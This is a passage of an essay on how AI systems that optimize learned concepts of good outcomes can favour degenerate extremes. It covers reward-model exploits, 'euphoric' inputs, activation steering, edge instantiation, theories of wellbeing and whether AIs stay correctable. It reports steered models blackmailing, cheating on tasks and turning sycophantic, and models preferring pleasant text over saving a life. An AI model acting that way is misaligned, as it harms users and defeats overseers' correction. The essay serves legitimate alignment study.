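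Nobody can try every longer answer, since even three tokens allow about 10^16 combinations. Christian and colleagues instead used gradients to suggest which tokens to swap, much as an image optimizer uses gradients to change pixels. They ran this search on the small model that scored "LOVE" highest.

"LOVE" had a rating of 4.6 alone and 9.0 between the asterisks that usually produce bold type. If this model's ratings follow the usual formula, that difference implies about a 99% chance that a person would prefer the version with asterisks. Raters may well prefer answers with some bold type, but surely not by that much when the answer is a single word.

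Searches over whole sentences produced text that was garbled but not random. One answer to "What is the best thing ever?" praised authentic love and ended "Keep it imperfections beautiful Cheers friend!" For the worst thing ever, a highly rated answer began with "PHD HERE" and ended with "This famous response WINS!" It contains an appeal to expertise and praise for itself, but nothing about what the worst thing is. Like the pictures from Fort and Whitaker's search that contained the prompt as written text, it has signs of a good answer instead of an actual answer.

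As the space of options grew, the highest-rated ones became odder, though they still looked more like caricatures than random noise. The search isn't guaranteed to find the highest-rated sentence, and a stronger search might find something stranger. It also covered only the smallest of the ten models, and Gao and colleagues' results suggest that larger models would be harder to exploit.

### Pictures and texts that models prefer

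Instead of training a model to rate things, researchers can ask it what it prefers. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* (2026) covers 56 language models. According to Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, the researchers showed each model pairs of conversations, laid out as if it had taken part in them, and asked which had made it "more happy / less sad". They then gave each experience an average value μ and a spread σ that best explained the choices. In the standard model of this kind,

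P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B)/√(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ is the proportion of a standard normal distribution below a given value. "Preference" here means a consistent pattern of choices, and doesn't imply that the model feels anything. The values fitted to the choices predicted them with 84.6% accuracy. A simple formula that read the values from the models' internal activity did almost as well, at 82.9%.

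The researchers next searched for "euphorics", inputs that a model prefers as strongly as possible. For images, they used the method that produces the classifier pictures, but maximized the model's preference instead of the "cat" score. *AI “Euphorics” Experiments* (2026), a walk-through of the study, describes a search that started from noise and changed the pixels over 500 steps. In one model, the image scored higher than the best natural picture after about 75 steps. Finished images ranked above at least 97% of 644 written descriptions, which included "cancer is cured" and "world hunger ends".

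These images look like colored noise to people, but the models described them as kittens, baby pandas, smiley faces, a smiling woman holding a laughing baby, and a Buddha in a lush garden.

The texts are quite different. The researchers produced them with reinforcement learning. An example from the Center for AI Safety describes sunlight through leaves, children's laughter, fresh bread and the hand of a loved one. It is easy to see why a system trained on human writing would favor such a text.

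The searches in pictures and in language didn't have the same freedom, so their results don't show that maxima are strange in pictures but sensible in language. According to theposthumanist's *When Will Enough Be Enough?*, an essay about the study, the researchers required these texts to describe something that could plausibly happen, and without that requirement the texts looked alien. This is weak evidence, because the essay is a polemic for the moral status of AIs and gives no example of an alien text. If the essay is right, though, the requirement did for the texts what Fort and Whitaker's layers did for pictures. It kept the search where the model's preferences were sensible, but didn't make those preferences any safer to maximize.

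An image optimized for one model also has little or no effect on another, according to *AI “Euphorics” Experiments*, whereas adversarial examples for one image classifier often fool others. This suggests that the noise exploits details of one model rather than a feature they all share. A text about sunlight and bread seems much more likely to score well with other models, since they can all read it, but that is only a guess.

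I think the models' descriptions of the noise are the most informative part of the study. The things they reported seeing include Yudkowsky's smiley-faces. The descriptions also suggest that two separate things went wrong. The model saw noise as kittens and babies, and it preferred kittens and babies to a cure for cancer. Better vision might remove the noise, but it would not change the model's preferences.

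The results with text support the same conclusion, and they don't involve any mistake of vision. The Center for AI Safety reports that models preferred a description of a cozy afternoon to curing cancer, and that in some contrived settings they chose the euphoric text over saving a human life. The wording of the question may explain part of this, since many people would admit that an afternoon with friends makes them happier than reading that a disease has been cured. The choice against a human life is harder to explain that way. The Center concludes that blindly maximizing the preferences of AIs is unlikely to produce outcomes that people want.

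### Whether the stated preferences are the model's own

Williams argues that experiments like these don't adequately distinguish states that work like pleasure or displeasure from preferences, judgments of value or role-play. Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University, similarly thinks the model may be representing what a helpful assistant would feel, as an actor would (Gioino, 2026, *Addiction, emotional distress, dread of dull tasks*). If so, the euphorics are the inputs the assistant character would claim to like best, which may differ from what guides the system when the stakes are high.

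Some evidence suggests that the preferences affect more than answers to questionnaires. The search used only choices between two options, but the resulting images also raised the models' happiness ratings from 5.3 to 6.5 out of 7 and made their writing more cheerful. The models' scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming barely changed, so the images weren't simply confusing them.

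In another test, a model had four options with nothing to distinguish them. One led to euphoric images, and the others led to pleasant pictures, unpleasant pictures, or images optimized to be disliked. The model had to try each option once and could then choose freely. Over 100 rounds, three models picked the euphoric option 61%, 78% and 82% of the time, compared with 25% for random choice. They had learned from experience which option led to the euphoric images. These were real choices, but they affected only what the model saw next.

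### Turning up a concept directly

Researchers can also raise a concept's activity directly, without searching for inputs that do so. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) did this with the pattern for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet. When they held it at ten times its highest normal level, the model described itself as the bridge. In May 2024, Anthropic demonstrated the effect with a version of the model that kept bringing up the bridge, whatever people asked about.

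The concept survived this treatment fairly well. The model still wrote about a recognizable bridge, though everything else suffered. But the experiment is quite unlike the search for the most cat-like picture. The researchers set the pattern's activity directly, so the experiment doesn't show which text or image would activate it most. It also doesn't show what the model would do if it valued the bridge. Byrnes's moon fan has an ordinary idea of the moon but values it extraordinarily, whereas the researchers made the idea of the bridge active whatever the model was thinking about.

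*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* warns that naming a pattern after the examples that activate it most strongly gives a false sense of security. Most of the time when the "Golden Gate Bridge" pattern is active, the text has nothing to do with the bridge. An AI that valued the pattern would therefore value something that matches its name only when the activity is high, and only in the kinds of text that people have checked.

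Later work has used concepts closer to good and bad. Williams describes a 2026 study in which Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 4.5 read stories about characters feeling 171 emotions, and extracted a pattern of activity for each emotion. The main way the patterns differed had a correlation of 0.81 with how pleasant people rate the emotions. Turning up the "desperate" pattern made the model more likely to use blackmail and to cheat on its tasks. Turning up the "loving" pattern made it more sycophantic.

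The result for "loving" is closer to a degenerate maximum than the talking bridge is, because flattery uses the language of affection without doing the other person much good. But Sofroniew and colleagues found that the model uses the same patterns for its own character, for the user and for people in stories. The change may therefore have made the model write like an overly affectionate character, so the result doesn't show that a model that valued love would value flattery.

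More than one laboratory has found these effects. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026), a brief survey, reports that directly editing a model's representations of emotion or welfare changed its behavior in every study that tried it, often in ways that matter for safety. Models trained only to predict text, and not yet to follow instructions, also have these representations. Training to predict text therefore seems to be enough to produce internal variables for good and bad that can affect behavior, but this doesn't show whether those variables are good enough to maximize.

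### Why none of these models chose among real outcomes

In Gao and colleagues' experiment, the options were answers, which the grader rated as text. An answer with a plan for ending hunger could get a high rating whether or not the plan would work. In Christian and colleagues' experiment, the researchers did the searching, so there was no agent. The models in the preference study chose between descriptions and pictures. One description was "cancer is cured", and choosing it had no effect on whether cancer was cured.

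That makes it hard to tell whether these models resemble the activation agent, which would cover the world with pictures of happy people, or the outcome agent, which wouldn't. The two agents may well make the same choices when all the options are pictures and sentences. A model that picks the cozy afternoon might still pick it if that meant leaving people to die of cancer, or it might correctly assume that its choice affects no one.

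Of these studies, a maze experiment described by Williams comes closest to testing a choice among outcomes. In it, Han and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a small language model to move around a grid, where one kind of tile earned a reward and another a penalty. The model's moves determined where it ended up, but the researchers had defined the reward exactly, so there was no learned concept of a good outcome for the model to maximize.

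A better test would put a language model in a detailed simulation where it can spend its resources either on improving simulated people's lives or on producing things that merely score well, such as cheerful pictures and flattering messages. The model would predict the results of many plans, rate those results by its own concept of a good life, and carry out the plan it rated highest. Researchers could then give it more plans to choose from and see whether the simulated people's lives kept improving or began to get worse, as in Gao and colleagues' curve.

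## Extreme and cheap cases that an accurate concept still admits

Even if an AI in such a simulation never mistook a cheerful picture for a person, and rated every ordinary life much as a thoughtful human would, the simulated people's lives could get worse as it considered more plans. The permanent smiles in *Magical Categories* are all real smiles. A concept can be free of perceptual errors even though the case that satisfies it best, or with the fewest resources, is one nobody wanted.

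### Criteria that agree in ordinary lives

People learn words such as "person" and "flourishing" from familiar cases, where several criteria usually give the same answer. A woman with close friends, good health and work she cares about probably enjoys her life, gets much of what she wants and finds her life meaningful. People can say she is flourishing without deciding which of these facts makes the word fit.

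At the extremes, the criteria favor different cases. Suppose enjoyment and meaning are both normally distributed across a million people, with a correlation of 0.9. The person who enjoys life most will be about 4.9 standard deviations above average in enjoyment, but only about 4.4 in meaning, so someone else probably has the most meaningful life. The disagreement is mild, because whoever comes first on one measure is still near the top on the other.

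The problem becomes much larger when an AI can create new kinds of lives instead of picking among existing ones. If a drug produces enjoyment with fewer resources than friends do, an AI that maximizes enjoyment has no reason to provide friends, and the resources it uses on the drug are unavailable for anything else.

Moral views that agree about ordinary cases can also disagree about extreme ones. In *An Even Deeper Atheism*, Carlsmith quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who points out that utilitarians, religious believers and people who live by strict rules all approve of charity and condemn stealing from the poor. Alexander writes that utilitarianism, taken far enough, would fill the universe with rats on heroin, while religious morality would have us spend all our time singing to God inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone. Neither world is even second best by the other view's standards.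 An AI could not learn which to build from more examples of charity and theft, because the two views agree about those.

### Why the best case tends to be an odd one

Yudkowsky calls the general problem "edge instantiation" because the highest-scoring solution tends to lie at an edge of what is possible. The 2016 article *Edge instantiation* explains this with computer scientist Stuart Russell's observation that maximizing some features of a solution tends to push unconstrained features to extreme values.

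For example, suppose an AI has resources R and wants as many flourishing people as possible. If each person costs c, it can support

N = R/c

people, so it makes c as small as its concept of flourishing allows. The AI has nothing against large homes, travel or privacy, but if its concept doesn't require them, they raise c and so lower N. If it picked at random from all the arrangements that count as flourishing, it might well pick a pleasant one. Maximizing N instead leads it to the most cramped.

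Adding a rule often just moves the problem to something the rule doesn't cover. In an example from the article, an AI told to fill a cauldron floods the workplace because more water gets a higher score. Its designers then forbid it to move more than 50 kilograms of material, so it builds other machines to move the water. Similarly, if designers required a large home for everyone, the AI that wants many people would give them less of something else.

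Carlsmith doesn't think Russell's observation is enough to show that a slightly wrong goal leads to disaster. He seems right, because the damage depends on how much the goal leaves out. Even according to the article, if human values were simple enough to specify in full, the most extreme strategy would be the one we wanted. A good concept of flourishing leaves out far less than "smiles" does, so an AI can push fewer things to extremes. But the concept would have to include everything that matters, even things that ordinary life has never put in doubt.

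### Six cases and three theories of wellbeing

Philosophers use "well-being" for what is ultimately good for a person, rather than merely useful to them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*, they usually divide theories of it into three kinds. *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* credits this division to Derek Parfit (1984). On hedonistic theories, the best life for someone is the happiest, which philosophers usually understand as the one with the best balance of pleasure over pain. On desire theories, it is the life that best fulfils the person's desires. On objective list theories, certain things are good or bad for people whether or not they want them, and typical goods include friendship and knowledge.

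The table applies these theories to six cases. It also lists whether each case would pass a perceptual classifier trained to recognize happy people, and whether it would fit a causally grounded concept of a person. Some entries are debatable.

| Case | Perceptual classifier | Causally grounded "person" | Pleasure | Satisfied desire | Objective list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture of a smile | Yes | No | No | No | No |
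| Smiling mannequin | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Permanently unconscious body | Yes, if someone poses its face | Disputed | No | Only for earlier wishes | No |
| Short simulated experience on repeat | No, unless a screen shows it | Disputed | Yes, if it feels pleasant | Yes, if the simulated mind wants nothing else | No |
| Contented person confined for life | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if they want nothing else | Mostly no |
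| Free society | Partly | Yes | Mostly | Mostly | Yes |

Causal grounding rules out counting a picture or a mannequin as a person, since neither gets hungry or answers questions. It doesn't settle whether a permanently unconscious body or a simulated experience counts as one. The body digests food and can catch flu, but it will never speak or remember anything. The simulated experience might be ten seconds of a mind laughing with its friends, which a computer runs again and again. As with other borderline cases, better prediction can't settle whether either is a person.

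The confined person is harder to exclude because she is a person by every test. Suppose she grew up in one comfortable room, likes it and has never wanted to leave. Her life goes well according to both a pleasure theory and a simple desire theory. Some philosophers count only the desires people would have if they were well informed. On that view her life may not count as going well, because she might want to leave if she knew what was outside. An objective list theory excludes her life only if the list includes freedom, company or something similar.

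The free society only partly passes the perceptual classifier, since many free people aren't smiling at any given moment. It also doesn't maximize pleasure or satisfied desire, because free people make themselves miserable and want conflicting things. An AI that maximized pleasure would prefer the repeated ten seconds if they felt pleasant.

An objective list gives the most acceptable answers here, but partly because its author can add whatever the last bad example lacked. It also admits extreme cases, such as people who have great knowledge and many achievements but enjoy none of it. If an AI required pleasure, satisfied desires and the goods on the list, only the free society would clearly pass. But the arrangement that met all three requirements with the fewest resources might be a small, sealed town of cheerful friends with an endless supply of puzzles, who never learn that there was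 once a larger world.

### The best life, the most lives and the cheapest life

An AI that maximizes flourishing would build a different world from one that aims only for enough of it. Suppose the AI has a million units of resources. It gives 70 points to a contented life in confinement, which uses 1 unit, 90 points to a free life, which uses 20, and 99 points to a life arranged perfectly in every detail, which uses 1,000.

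An AI that wants to make the best life it can arranges one life perfectly. If it wants the highest total instead, it builds a million cells, because a million confined lives give 70 million points, compared with 4.5 million from 50,000 free lives and 99,000 from 1,000 perfect ones. If it has only a weak preference, which 10,000 lives rated at least 70 would fully satisfy, it still builds cells, but only 10,000, and uses the other 990,000 units for something else.

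A weak preference with a threshold therefore favors outcomes that use few resources over intense ones. Nobody in the 10,000 cells is ecstatic, because raising a life from 70 points to 71 would take resources and gain the AI nothing. This world is more like the smallest image file that a classifier still labels "cat" than the most cat-like image.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare humans to farm animals in *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book Carlsmith was answering. Factory farms keep hens in very unpleasant conditions because that is the cheapest way to get eggs, and breeders have produced chickens with breasts so large that the birds can't walk. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI that valued humans for their symmetry, or for the truths they discover, would likewise breed more suitable humans and store them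 using few resources or, more likely, find something that served the purpose better than any human.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that an AI that cared about our welfare for its own sake would be a different matter. How different depends on how high its threshold is. If a law sets a minimum cage size, farmers will usually give hens that much space and little more, but the hens are still better off than without the law. In the example, an AI with a threshold of 85 points would use 200,000 units to give 10,000 people free lives. So a weak preference could produce a decent world if the threshold is high enough and the rating covers everything the AI might skimp on.

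If an AI gains nothing from going above the threshold, it has a reason to save resources whenever it has another use for them. This is true even if the AI is very powerful and the savings are tiny. Leaving the Earth its sunlight, for example, would take less than a billionth of the Sun's output. Carlsmith quotes an argument by Yudkowsky and Soares that an AI with a huge mix of preferences will probably have at least one that it can never fully satisfy, so it can always use a little more matter and energy. He objects that AIs may not have such a varied mix.

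The hope is more reasonable if the preference weakens gradually instead of stopping at a threshold. A free life scores 20 points more than a confined one and uses 19 more units. The AI will choose the free life if one extra point is worth more to it than 0.95 units used elsewhere.

A threshold also doesn't guarantee moderation. *Edge instantiation* describes an AI that gets a score of 1 if the cauldron contains at least four buckets of water, and 0 otherwise. The AI can still raise its chance of success from 99.9% to 99.99% by building more machines that keep refilling the cauldron in case something goes wrong. Free people sometimes ruin their lives, so an AI that wanted to be sure everyone stayed above 85 points might supervise them very closely. Designers could tell it to accept any plan with at least a 99.9% chance of success, but close supervision would also meet that standard, and the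 AI might choose it for some other reason.

### Whether small errors ruin the future

Yudkowsky's 2009 essay *Value is Fragile* is the best-known argument that nearly right values can be worthless. Besides the mind without boredom, which replays one perfect moment forever, he imagines two minds that each lack one human value. One wants the feelings of making a discovery, falling in love and helping a friend, but doesn't care whether any of these things happen. The other makes real discoveries but doesn't value experience, so nobody is conscious to enjoy them. Yudkowsky wasn't sure that this second mind is possible.

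He would welcome a future full of beings whose lives he could never understand, but he thinks only a mind with something like human values would create such a future. He claims that more than one kind of omission is fatal, though not that every error is.

In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, also on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares write that they don't find the outcome in the boredom example plausible. Engineers who could give an AI every good value except a love of novelty could almost surely also keep it from acting until they had finished.

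Grace used the comparison with noseless faces to argue that learning produces slight errors, not missing parts. She also asks what a slight but catastrophic error would look like. She doubts that an AI valuing satisfaction a little too much relative to joy would be a disaster. She adds that people's values differ, and that one person might reach different values depending on how their reflection happened to go. A range of values is therefore acceptable, and a well-trained AI's values might fall within it.

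Misjudging the relative importance of two values can do much less harm than leaving one out. Suppose the value of a future is x^0.4 × y^0.6, where x is the share of resources spent on novelty, y is the share spent on pleasure, and x + y = 1. The best choice is x = 0.4. An AI that swapped the two exponents would choose x = 0.6 and still achieve 92% of the best possible value, while an AI that left out novelty would choose x = 0 and produce no value.

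More generally, let U be the true value of an outcome and V the AI's rating of it, and suppose they never differ by more than ε for any outcome the AI could bring about. If v is the outcome the AI rates highest and u is the one that is really best, then

U(v) ≥ V(v) − ε ≥ V(u) − ε ≥ U(u) − 2ε

so the AI loses at most 2ε, however hard it searches. This supports Grace as long as the errors are small everywhere. But training shows only that they are small on cases like the training examples.

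Leaving out a value can look like a small error in training. Almost everyone on record who feels they have a loyal friend does have one. A rating that ignores whether the friend exists would fit nearly all of these lives, but would fail badly once an AI could supply the feeling without the friend. So learning from examples could produce the kind of gap Yudkowsky describes. But an AI is probably more likely to miss values that nobody has ever had to defend than the ones in his examples. People have written a great deal about false happiness and endlessly repeated days, and an AI trained on that writing would learn that we object to them.

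Carlsmith questions how far the argument extends. In its general form, the argument is that two slightly different value systems agree fairly well about a limited set of options but not about a vastly larger one. In the larger set, the option that is best by one system is, on average, no better by the other than an option picked at random. This applies Kwa and colleagues' result about heavy-tailed errors to whole value systems.

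The argument applies to humans as well as AIs. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be content with endless repetition of the best experience, or with wonderful experiences that have no connection to reality. By Yudkowsky's account, these friends would destroy nearly everything of value. Two people who both wanted to fill the universe with the best possible pleasure might disagree slightly about which pleasure that is, and each would then regard the other's universe as almost worthless. By the same argument, a person could even be at odds with their own later self if reading a book had changed their values a little.

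Carlsmith doesn't accept this conclusion. He expects that a great many people, given total control, would create something far better than a universe full of paperclips, the standard example of a worthless goal. Other people's values might also converge with ours after enough reflection, but he considers this a strong assumption that nobody has defended. If humans can differ from one another without ruining each other's ideal futures, then some differences between humans and AIs may also be harmless. This is a good reason to doubt the most general version of the argument, but it is weaker evidence about any particular AI, which may differ from us more than we differ from one another.

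Carlsmith also thinks much of the trouble comes from imagining that a single agent takes control of everything and then optimizes extremely hard. People have always lived together without sharing exactly the same values. They also rely on checks and balances, so they rarely find out what their neighbors would do with absolute power. A commenter on the essay argues that if adding powerful beings with different values always made things worse for us, ordinary population growth would be bad for us too, which seems wrong. But Carlsmith warns that sharing power among several AIs would not help much if none of them valued anything good.

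### Letting people judge for themselves

An AI could avoid choosing a theory of wellbeing by valuing whatever people want. Yudkowsky and Soares think this makes the problem easier in principle, since nobody would have to list every human value and give it a weight. The AI would only need a goal that pointed to humanity and to what people are trying to do, or would try to do if they were wiser. They still consider giving an AI such a goal far beyond present methods.

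People may already do something similar. *The Preference Fulfillment Hypothesis* proposes that when we care about someone, we mentally simulate them to predict what they would want, and we value the outcomes the simulated person prefers. If so, caring about others doesn't require a complete theory of what is good for them.

Deferring to people also handles several of the difficult cases in the table. If an AI asked people today, very few would agree to spend their lives in one room or to be replaced by ten seconds of simulated laughter. People could also object to possibilities that no philosopher had thought to rule out.

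But "what people want" has several criteria, which also agree mainly in ordinary cases. Gorman (2022) points out that people often don't say what they want. Their choices aren't a reliable guide either, since people are often irrational, and irrelevant changes in the presentation of the options can affect what they choose. An AI would have to decide how much weight to give to what people say, what they do, and what they would want after thinking it over.

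Yudkowsky and Soares describe some ways this could go wrong, as illustrations rather than predictions. An AI might grant every wish within a fixed budget, including someone's wish for the end of humanity. It might separate people to stop them from killing one another. It might hold everyone to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. Or it might count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes, tiny worms that are the most numerous animals.

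Some of these examples are less worrying than they sound. Someone who is trying to help usually stops when the other person objects, and an AI that predicts people well would know that people would hate to be separated. But predicting objections helps less with a long series of small changes, if people accept each one and end up in a situation they would have refused at the start.

An AI that wants everyone alive to approve of their situation can still save resources by ensuring there are fewer people or, as Hibbard feared, by making people easier to please. Designers could tell the AI to count only the judgments people made before it had any influence on them, but then later generations would have no say, and the people whose views did count would be judging worlds they had never lived in.

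Predicting whether people would approve of a plan is also different from letting them refuse it. If an AI misjudges people's wishes but they can stop its plan, the world is no worse off. Yudkowsky and Soares say that in practice it matters much more whether an AI will let people correct it than whether its idea of their wishes is exactly right, but they expect this willingness to be hard to maintain as AIs become more capable. A right to refuse protects people only if they can recognize what they are losing. The woman who grew up in one comfortable room, for example, might well refuse an offer to open the door because she doesn't know what she is missing.
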